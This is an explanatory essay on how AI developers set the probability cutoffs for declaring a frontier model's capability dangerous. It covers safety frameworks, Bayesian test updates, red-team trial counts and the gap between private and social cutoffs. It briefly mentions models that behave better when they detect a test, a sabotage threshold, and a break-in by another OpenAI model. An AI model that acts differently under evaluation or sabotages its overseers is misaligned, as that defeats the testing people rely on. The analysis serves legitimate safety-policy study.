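# Private and socially optimal cutoffs for declaring an AI capability dangerous

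## What does it mean to designate a dangerous capability, and what follows from a wrong call?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new one for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. The tests seldom give a clear yes or no, but the company still has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous. If it treats a harmless model as dangerous, it pays for unnecessary precautions, and its customers wait or go without. If it treats a dangerous model as harmless, most of the people who suffer have no connection with the company. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, addresses how sure the company should be before it acts. The answer depends on how bad each mistake is and, for the company's own choice, on who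 bears the harm.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling this decision. It usually starts with a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer tests its models against the description, then decides whether to make a *designation*, which formally treats the model as having the ability and triggers safeguards set out in the framework. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them.

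The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Models can reach a High level or, above it, a Critical one. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A Critical designation calls for stronger safeguards both during development and before release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These include isolated test environments, limits on network access, tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and monitoring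 that can interrupt the model.

A developer can still release a model after designating its capabilities dangerous. OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, with added protections, as it reported in *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). These rules may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

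Anthropic's framework was originally stricter. According to GovAI, the 2023 version set required protections for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to the latter on its own, reasoning that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

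The policy has four thresholds. The first covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can replace scarce experts in designing new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they might plausibly sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, especially AI research. For the first threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes programs called classifiers that screen for dangerous use, special access for vetted users, payments to people who find ways round the defences, and security controls.

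If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic must submit its public Risk Report to outside reviewers if it has blacked out important parts. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will also delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

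### Capability threshold, cutoff and risk threshold

People use the word "threshold" for several different things in this field, and the confusion matters.

The capability threshold defines what ability counts, and even this can be hard to specify. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised that definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the idea has been difficult to define precisely.

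The *cutoff* is the probability above which a developer designates a capability, based on how likely it thinks the capability is to be present. Two companies could adopt the same capability threshold word for word, run the same tests, get the same results and still decide differently, because one acts at 10% and the other waits for 60%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its cutoff as a number, so readers have to infer it from the wording. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model met the Critical level, and by September it believed that the model did. OpenAI's confidence changed between those dates while the description of the ability stayed the same. "Cannot rule out" suggests a low cutoff and "believe" a much higher one, although neither phrase gives a number.

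Anthropic's language varies too. Its 2024 revision required a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, which puts the burden of proof on showing safety and so implies a low cutoff. The current sabotage threshold includes a standard of certainty in its description, since it applies once sabotage is "plausible". The research threshold applies if Anthropic "determines" that a model has met it, which could mean almost any level of confidence.

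A *risk threshold* sets how much expected harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. An AI threshold might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

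A model that certainly has a dangerous ability can still pose little risk, perhaps because few people want to misuse it or because society has good defences. Risk can also be unacceptably high when a model is fairly unlikely to have an ability, if that ability would be harmful enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. They still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. In their scheme, a company first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the ability that would push risk past the tolerable level.

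The scheme's proponents acknowledge that a company that must keep its estimated risk under a fixed limit has a reason to produce low estimates. The scheme also still needs a cutoff, because a developer can be unsure whether a particular model has a given capability, even if capabilities may be easier to measure than risks.

(There are also *compute thresholds*, such as the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend them only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.)

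### How test results change a probability

A cutoff is a probability, so the developer needs a probability to compare with it. The developer's estimate of how likely the capability is before it looks at a test result, perhaps based on the performance of earlier models, is the *prior probability*. It then uses Bayes' rule to update this estimate in light of the result, which gives the *posterior probability*.

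Suppose that 10 of 100 models like the one under test have the capability, and that the test flags 80% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. It will then flag 8 of the 10 capable models and 18 of the other 90. Since 8 of the 26 flags are correct, a flag raises the probability that a model has the capability from a prior of 10% to a posterior of about 31%. A result of no flag lowers it to just under 3%, since 2 of the 74 unflagged models have the capability.

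*Odds* express the same information as a ratio of the chance that the capability is present to the chance that it is absent. The prior odds here are 1 to 9. A capable model is four times as likely as an incapable one to set off the test (80% against 20%), so a flag multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

After the flag, the model still probably lacks the capability. The cutoff determines whether a 31% probability is enough for a designation. Real evidence is much messier, because nobody has 100 comparable models to count. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it would like. The posterior a developer uses in its decision therefore depends partly on the judgement of its own staff.

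### Four outcomes, and who pays

The capability is either present or absent, and the developer either designates the model or doesn't.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer designates** | Correct designation: the safeguards cost money and time, and they reduce the expected harm | *Over-designation* (a false positive): the same kinds of cost, with no such harm to prevent |
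| **Developer does not designate** | *Missed capability* (a false negative): the model goes ahead without the safeguards it needed | Correct clearance: no extra safeguards, and no need for them |

The loss from each mistake is measured relative to the right decision in the same column. *L* is the total loss to everyone from an over-designation. It includes delay, spending on safeguards and the useful work that restrictions block, minus any other benefits of the safeguards. *H* is the loss from a missed capability, which is the expected harm that designation would have prevented, minus the losses that even a correct designation causes. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability, since a missed capability might not lead to disaster in most cases.

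Setting a capability threshold in the wrong place is a different error from misjudging whether a model meets it. The threshold might describe an ability too weak to matter or too strong to give early warning of danger. A developer could then judge every model correctly and still end up with the wrong safeguards.

The two costs fall on different people, and the developer bears much of *L*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that the company had paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These examples show what strict safeguards can cost, but they don't measure over-designation, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by another of its models and later concluded that Astra did have the capability.

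Users also lose out, through delays and refused requests, and so do third parties at home who never use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair weaknesses in their systems. Blocking those repairs also harms the people whose data the systems hold. Users and third parties abroad face similar losses, and if the delay holds back a lasting improvement, say in medicine, people not yet born lose a little too.

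The harm from a missed capability spreads much more widely. The developer may lose customers, reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. Its users may suffer too, but an epidemic or a failed power grid would hurt them no more than anyone else. Such harms cross borders easily. Anthropic set its threshold on new weapons with events at least as bad as COVID-19 in mind. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes threats to human existence, from which people not yet born could lose the most because they might never live.

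An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. When a developer fails to designate a dangerous capability, the resulting harm to strangers is an externality. So is the loss of repair work that an over-designation blocks. Nearly every designation decision has externalities on both sides, so their size relative to the developer's own costs matters more than their presence.

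### A running example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer has a new model that may have a dangerous capability. An over-designation would cost everyone combined $1 billion, so *L* = $1 billion. If the capability is present and the developer misses it, the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 5 percentage points higher than it would have been with the safeguards. The added expected loss is 5% of $1 trillion, so *H* = $50 billion. (Strictly, one should subtract the cost of designating. If that is also about $1 billion, *H* is $49 billion, but the example uses the round number.) The *cost ratio*, *H* divided by *L*, is therefore 50.

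The *loss share*, *a*, is the fraction of *L* that falls on the developer, and the *harm share*, *b*, is the fraction of *H* that does. Here *a* is 50% and *b* is 2%.

| | Over-designation | Missed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost to everyone else | $0.5 billion | $49 billion |
| Total | $1 billion (*L*) | $50 billion (*H*) |

None of these figures comes from a real model or company, and choosing a different catastrophe could raise or lower *H* by a factor of a hundred. With these figures, a missed capability costs the developer twice as much as an over-designation does, and it costs everyone together fifty times as much.

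## At what probability should a capability be declared present?

The simplest case has a single decision maker who bears all the losses from wrongly declaring a capability present and from failing to declare one that is. No real developer is in that position, but this assumption makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, once all the test results are in. If the decision maker designates the model, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that this is an over-designation, which costs *L*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the decision maker doesn't designate it, there is a probability *p* of a missed capability, which costs *H*, so the expected loss is *p* × *H*. Designating is better when

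*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

and a little algebra turns this into

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the cutoff. In the running example it is 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $0.99 billion from designating and $0.5 billion from not designating, so the decision maker should let the model go ahead without the designation. At 3%, the losses are $0.97 billion and $1.5 billion, so the decision maker should designate.

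This means designating a model that almost certainly lacks the capability. Suppose a developer designates 100 models that each have a 3% chance of having it. On average, 97 of those designations are mistakes that together cost $97 billion, and the other three avoid $150 billion in losses.

The rule comes from Bayesian decision theory and is not specific to AI. In that theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost given what the decision maker believes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for programs that sort cases into classes when some errors cost more than others. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the cutoff in the form used here, the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, derived the same cutoff in the 1970s for deciding when to treat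 a patient who may be ill.

The rule is often easier to use in odds. Dividing both sides of the first inequality by (1 − *p*) × *H* gives *p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*H*, so the decision maker designates once the odds on the capability exceed 1 to the cost ratio. In the running example, that threshold is 1 to 50. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a decision maker who can't put a dollar figure on either mistake can still apply it by judging how many times worse one is than the other.

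| Cost ratio (*H*/*L*) | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

"More likely than not" is the right standard only in the top row, where the two mistakes are equally bad.

### Why *H* has to be net

*H* is net of the losses that even a correct designation causes. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, likewise build their cost ratio from differences between four costs, one for each combination of action and true state.

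Suppose the safeguards cost *K* whether or not the capability is present. If it is present, the model would cause an expected gross harm of *G* without the safeguards, which prevent a fraction *e* of that harm.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Designate** | *K* + (1 − *e*)*G* | *K* |
| **Don't designate** | *G* | 0 |

Subtracting within each column gives *L* = *K* and *H* = *eG* − *K*. The sum *L* + *H* is then just *eG*, and the cutoff becomes

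*p* > *K* / (*eG*).

The two forms are equivalent, and the second means that the safeguards are worth paying for if the harm they are expected to prevent, *p* × *eG*, is greater than their cost, *K*.

Some further invented figures fit the running example. Let the safeguards cost $1 billion. Let a model with the capability carry a 10% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, so that *G* is $100 billion, and let the safeguards halve that chance. Then *eG* is $50 billion and the cutoff is exactly 2%. (The slight difference from 1/51 comes from rounding *H*.)

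Forgetting to subtract *K* causes a larger error in the cutoff when the cost of the safeguards is closer to the harm they could prevent. If the safeguards cost $1 billion and could prevent $1 billion of harm, they break even only when the capability is certain to be present, so the correct cutoff is 100%. Someone who used the gross figure for *H* would get 50%, and at a probability of 60% would spend $1 billion to prevent an expected $0.6 billion of harm.

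The second form also shows that weaker safeguards raise the cutoff. If the safeguards in the example prevented 10% of the harm instead of half, the cutoff would rise from 2% to 10%. If they prevented less than 1%, they wouldn't be worth their cost even for a model that certainly had the capability. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) reach the same formula for medicine, where the cutoff is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of its effectiveness and the severity of the disease.

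Each possible response to a dangerous capability, such as adding safeguards or delaying or withholding the model, has its own cost and effectiveness, and therefore its own cutoff. A high cutoff for one developer's safeguards applies only to those safeguards. Otherwise, the developer with the worst safeguards would have the best excuse for not designating. Suppose a lighter package of safeguards costs $100 million and would prevent 10% of the harm, or $10 billion. It is worth adopting if the probability that the capability is present is above 1%. The full package costs another $900 million and would prevent another $40 billion of harm, so upgrading to it is worthwhile only above 2.25%. Between these two cutoffs, the lighter package is the best choice. A framework that ties a single designation to a fixed bundle of safeguards doesn't allow this intermediate response.

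Here *p* is the probability that a model has the capability, and its cutoff shouldn't be applied to the probability of a catastrophe. Doing so would be a form of the double counting that Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent. In the example, a model with a 10% chance of having the capability has a 1% overall chance of causing the catastrophe without safeguards. An analyst who compared that 1% with the 2% cutoff would wrongly clear the model, because the 2% cutoff already allows for the fact that a dangerous capability usually won't lead to a catastrophe. The matching cutoff for the probability of a catastrophe is 0.2%, and the model is well above that.

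### From a test result to a decision

Bayes' rule gives the probability to compare with the cutoff after each test result. In the earlier example, a flag multiplied the odds by four, which is the flag's *likelihood ratio*. A clean result from the same test has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, since 20% of capable models produce one, compared with 80% of models without the capability.

A developer should designate when the posterior odds exceed *L*/*H*. It follows that the likelihood ratio has to exceed

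1 / (cost ratio × prior odds).

So the evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake is and what the developer believed beforehand, neither of which depends on the test.

Suppose two developers have the same cost ratio of 50, run this test on similar models and get the same clean result. They differ only in their priors.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 10% | 5% |
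| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | 1 to 19 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to designate | above 0.18 | above 0.38 |
| Likelihood ratio of the clean result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Posterior probability | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Decision | Designate | Don't designate |

Both have followed the rule correctly. Developer A would also have designated after a flag, which raises its probability to 31%. The test could not have changed its decision, so for this purpose it was a waste of money. At the other extreme, a developer with a prior of 0.1% should clear the model even after a flag, which raises the probability to only 0.4%.

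Many tests produce a score instead of a flag, so developers choose a pass mark. A fixed pass mark implies a prior and a cost ratio, even if nobody wrote them down. As models improve, the prior probability of a dangerous capability goes up, and a pass mark that was strict enough for last year's models becomes too lenient.

### How much a clean result can prove

With a cutoff of 1% or 2%, clearing a model is the hard part. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many clean trials that takes. Red-teaming means attacking a model to make it misbehave, and a trial is clean if no attack produces a harmful output.

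Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often the model gives harmful outputs. Under "elevated risk" the rate is *u*, and under "acceptable risk" it is a fixed fraction of *u*, called the improvement ratio, which Kaur sets at one half. The chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> under the first hypothesis and (1 − *u*/2)<sup>*n*</sup> under the second. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result. The required number of trials is the smallest *n* that brings this ratio down to 1/(cost ratio × prior odds), the same cutoff as above.

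With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, a clean result has to cut the odds by a factor of 100.

| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for only the first row. For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the requirement exceeds 900,000 trials, while Kaur takes 100,000 as a practical limit. Developer A, with its prior of 10% and cost ratio of 50, would need fewer trials, but the same formula still gives about 34,000 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

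The number of trials needed here depends far more on how rare the harm is than on how strict the cutoff is. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten, while raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it, because each clean trial reduces the odds that the capability is present by the same factor.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If an acceptable model never produced the harmful output, the two hypotheses would be further apart and about half as many trials would be enough. The assumption that trials are independent is more worrying, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the rest. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a suite is equivalent to only about 29% as many independent trials, so the first row would require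 roughly 3,100 trials instead of 915. Test prompts may also differ from what real attackers try, and some models behave better when they detect a test.

A designation raises a further problem because it depends on whether the model *can* do something, not how often it does. Kaur treats this case separately. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence of the capability. A benchmark run with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence against it, however many prompts the benchmark contains, because a model that would produce the output only under some rare method of attack would very likely pass too. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds the same asymmetry into its theoretical model of testing, where the most dangerous ability testers detect is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

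Better tests help much more than bigger ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers gets the harmful output from 90% of models with elevated risk and from 10% of acceptable ones (Kaur's figures, chosen for illustration). A clean campaign, in which the team fails to get the harmful output, cuts the odds that the model has elevated risk by a factor of nine. Three independent clean campaigns cut the odds more than 92,097 passive prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. One clean campaign would lower Developer A's probability from 10% to about 1.2%, below its cutoff.

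This calculation requires knowing both percentages. The 90% has to be measured by trying the same attack on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The 10% is even harder to estimate and matters just as much. If the attackers succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a clean campaign cuts the odds that the capability is present by only a third. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

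A developer with a strict cutoff and a substantial prior probability that its model has the capability will therefore often be unable to clear the model using passive benchmarks alone. It can either pay for tests that better distinguish models with the capability from those without it, or declare the capability present.

### What if nobody can state the probability?

All of this requires a value for *p*, which many people doubt anyone can supply. The rule also needs *p* to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of cases given a 10% probability turn out to be positive. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that without calibration the cost-based cutoff is no longer the best one. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening with a cutoff of one third, in which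 an overconfident program estimates a true probability of 40% as 23%, so a patient who belongs above the cutoff falls below it. Humans make such errors too, even with plenty of data. Nixon and colleagues cite a study of 553 medical practitioners who widely overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after a test.

The data are much thinner for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a well-tested theory, and that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither. These forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 12% among AI experts, while the 25th-percentile estimate among forecasting specialists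 was at least a hundred times lower. We can't tell from track records who is right, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a probability below 1%.

Their objection is to forecasts of extinction, however, and they accept forecasts of more measurable things, such as how AI will perform on capability benchmarks. Whether a particular model can break into a particular kind of network is closer to these measurable things, since testers can try it. The objection applies more strongly to *H*, which includes the chance that a capability leads to catastrophe. Being able to test for the capability doesn't help much with this, because the rule multiplies the odds on the capability by the cost ratio, so a tenfold error in either has the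 same effect on the result.

Developers' frameworks don't supply the missing numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Some researchers are trying to fill the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked steps and give each a probability that depends on the steps before it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but for biological risk it still needs expert estimates of how much AI helps an attacker at each stage.

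One reply is that a developer who clears a model without stating a probability still acts as if it had one. If its cost ratio is 50, it is acting as if *p* were below 2%. The complete class theorems in decision theory make this point more generally. They show that, under fairly broad conditions, any decision rule that isn't outperformed overall by another rule is equivalent to following Bayes' rule with some prior, or is the limit of such rules. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let other people check who has been right. This is a good argument for writing the number down, but doing so doesn't make the number more accurate.

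#### Using a range

The developer may not need a single estimate of *p*. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2020) recommends reporting only the range that the data and believable assumptions support, even if it is embarrassingly wide. The paper's range for the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus by late April 2020 was 0.4% to 52.5%. A wide range can still be enough to decide on a designation. If the developer is confident only that *p* lies between 3% and 60%, it should designate, because the whole range is above the 2% cutoff.

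If the range straddles the cutoff, the developer needs another criterion, and Manski discusses two. Under *maximin*, the developer picks the action whose worst case is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, the developer picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. When the only choice is whether to make the designation, the developer compares the cutoff with the top of the range under maximin and with the midpoint under minimax regret.

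If the probability that the capability is present could be anywhere from 0% to 3%, a developer using maximin designates the model, because 3% is above the cutoff. A developer using minimax regret clears it, because designating could waste $1 billion if the true probability is 0%, while clearing could cost at most about $0.5 billion more than designating if it is 3%. If the range extends to 10%, the maximum regret from clearing rises to about $4.1 billion, and the developer designates the model under both criteria.

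Maximin has a serious drawback. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in the problems it studies, maximin rules keep the status quo whatever the data show. A developer using maximin could similarly keep designating a capability despite any amount of reassuring evidence, as long as it couldn't bring the top of its range below 2%. Manski has mainly used minimax regret, and still concentrates on it in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (2025).

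#### Aversion to unknown odds

People also tend to dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. *Ambiguity preferences for health* (2018) describes Daniel Ellsberg's classic illustration. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Ellsberg conjectured that people would prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences.

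Ambiguity aversion could move the cutoff in either direction. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, find that ambiguity-averse doctors are more willing to treat when they are unsure how likely the disease is, and less willing when they are unsure how likely the treatment is to work. The same holds in the running example. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of $0 or $4 billion, and designating it costs $1 billion or $3 billion. Both average $2 billion, but the cost of designating varies less, so an ambiguity-averse developer prefers it. Now suppose *p* is known to be 2% and the safeguards are equally likely to work perfectly or not at all. Clearing costs $2 billion either way, while designating costs $1 billion or $3 billion, so the same developer prefers to clear.

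Whether ignorance is a reason for caution therefore depends on what the developer doesn't know. People also disagree about whether a public body should give any weight to this aversion. Sevim and Felder cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argues that regulators shouldn't let anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions. Others think it sensible to be careful about beliefs that are partly arbitrary. A regulator who agreed with Fleurbaey would use the average and be indifferent in both examples.

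#### Testing the inputs

*Sensitivity analysis* means varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the decision changes. If *H* in the running example could be anywhere from $10 billion to $500 billion, the cutoff ranges from 9.1% down to 0.2%. A developer who thinks the capability has a 10% chance of being present should designate it anywhere in that range, so they don't need a more precise estimate of *H*. A developer who puts the chance at 1% needs to know whether *H* is above $99 billion, because only then should they designate.

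For cases like this, Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability and calculating how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. This avoids having to estimate how bad each error would be. Their example is a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing an infection. Treating her makes sense only if failing to treat a coming infection is at least 16 times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics. They judge that it isn't, and advise waiting. The required ratio is also 16 for an AI model with a 6% chance of having a dangerous capability, so a developer who accepted a ratio anywhere near the running example's 50 would declare the capability present.

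Varying the inputs can't correct for harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central difficulty with frontier AI. Analysts can't assign a probability to an event that isn't on their list, and lists tend to come from past experience. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimated their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium. If such an exercise revealed another $50 billion of expected harm that the safeguards would prevent, *H* in the running example would double and the cutoff would fall to about 1%. Carpenter and colleagues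 expect some estimates of harm to fall instead, since a vague fear can look much less likely once someone writes out each step.

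## How does the cutoff move when others bear the harm?

A real developer bears only part of the loss from wrongly declaring a capability dangerous, and usually a much smaller part of the harm from missing a dangerous one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, sees this mismatch as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had already pointed out that the victims could include future generations, who have no way to penalise a company.

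A developer that looks only at its own costs uses the same rule as someone who bears everything, but with different numbers. An over-designation costs it *aL* and a missed capability costs it *bH*. Its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *aL* if it designates and *p* × *bH* if it doesn't, so it designates when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *aL*/(*bH*) = (*a*/*b*) × (*L*/*H*).

In odds, the social cutoff is *L*/*H*, so the developer's private cutoff is *a*/*b* times the social one. In the running example, *a*/*b* is 50% divided by 2%, or 25, so the private cutoff is odds of 25 to 50, or 1 to 2, instead of 1 to 50. As a probability, the cutoff rises from about 2% to about 33%.

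This applies a standard result in the economics of accidents to capability designation. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that care is efficient when the cost of one more precaution equals its benefit to society. Someone who pays for the precaution but gets only a small share of the benefit will take much less care than that. Designating at a low probability is a precaution, so developers do too little of it when *b* is small compared with *a*.

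The next table keeps the cost ratio at 50 and the loss share at 50%, and varies the developer's share of the harm.

| Harm share (*b*) | *a*/*b* | Private cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 25 | 33% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 91% |

The developer in the first row ignores half the harm but still chooses the social cutoff, because it also ignores half the loss from over-designation. A developer that bore 2% of each would also choose it. A common objection is that AI has large benefits for outsiders as well as risks, so ignoring both might leave the developer's cutoff unchanged. Weil accepts that such benefits may exist but would rather subsidise them directly than excuse developers from responsibility for the harm they cause. With *b* at 2%, the two omissions cancel out only if other people bear 98% of the loss from an over-designation, and in the running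 example they bear half.

*H* is net of the cost of designating, so *b* has to be a share of the net harm, and it is easy to use a share of the gross harm by mistake. Suppose the developer bears 2% of the gross harm that the safeguards would prevent ($1 billion of $50 billion) and half of the safeguards' $1 billion cost. Missing the capability then leaves it only $0.5 billion worse off than correctly designating it, so its cutoff is 50% instead of 33%. If it bore less than 1% of the gross harm, the safeguards would cost it more than they saved it even when the capability was certain to be present, so it would never gain by designating, however good its tests were.

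### The band between the two cutoffs

Suppose the tests leave a 10% probability that the model in the running example has the capability. The expected losses are then as follows.

| | Designate | Don't designate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.45 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Everyone else | $0.45 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Total | $0.9 billion | $5 billion |

The developer doesn't designate the capability as dangerous, which saves it $0.35 billion in expectation and leaves everyone else $4.45 billion worse off. In principle, the others could pay the developer $0.4 billion to designate it, and both sides would gain. But the possible victims of an epidemic are scattered across the world and have no way to make the offer.

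Models below 2% are cleared under both the private and social cutoffs, and models above 33% are designated dangerous under both. All the damage comes from models in between, where the two cutoffs give different results.

| Probability of the capability | Developer's expected saving from not designating | Extra expected loss to everyone combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.43 billion | $1.6 billion |
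| 10% | $0.35 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 20% | $0.20 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 30% | $0.05 billion | $14.3 billion |

The developer has the least at stake in the mistakes that cost the most overall. At 30% it is close to indifferent, and about $50 million more in favor of the other choice would change a decision that costs everyone combined $14.3 billion.

The total harm from the gap depends on how many models fall between the two cutoffs. If testing always ended with a probability near 0% or near 100%, a developer with a 33% cutoff would make the same decisions as one with a 2% cutoff. Kaur's trial counts suggest that testing is seldom that conclusive. A model that has passed every test its developer could afford may still have a probability of 5%, which the developer would accept even though it is too high for everyone else.

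*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contains the closest published model, which has one developer, *N* identical households and an AI system that may harm people who don't use it. The developer is a monopolist that charges users the most they are willing to pay, so it collects the whole benefit of release and bears the whole loss from withholding (in the terms used here, *a* is 100%). It weights the harm to outsiders only by χ, which is 0 if the harm doesn't affect the developer and 1 if the developer suffers as much as a single household does. A social planner, an imaginary decision maker who counts everyone's costs, weights the same harm by *N* + χ.

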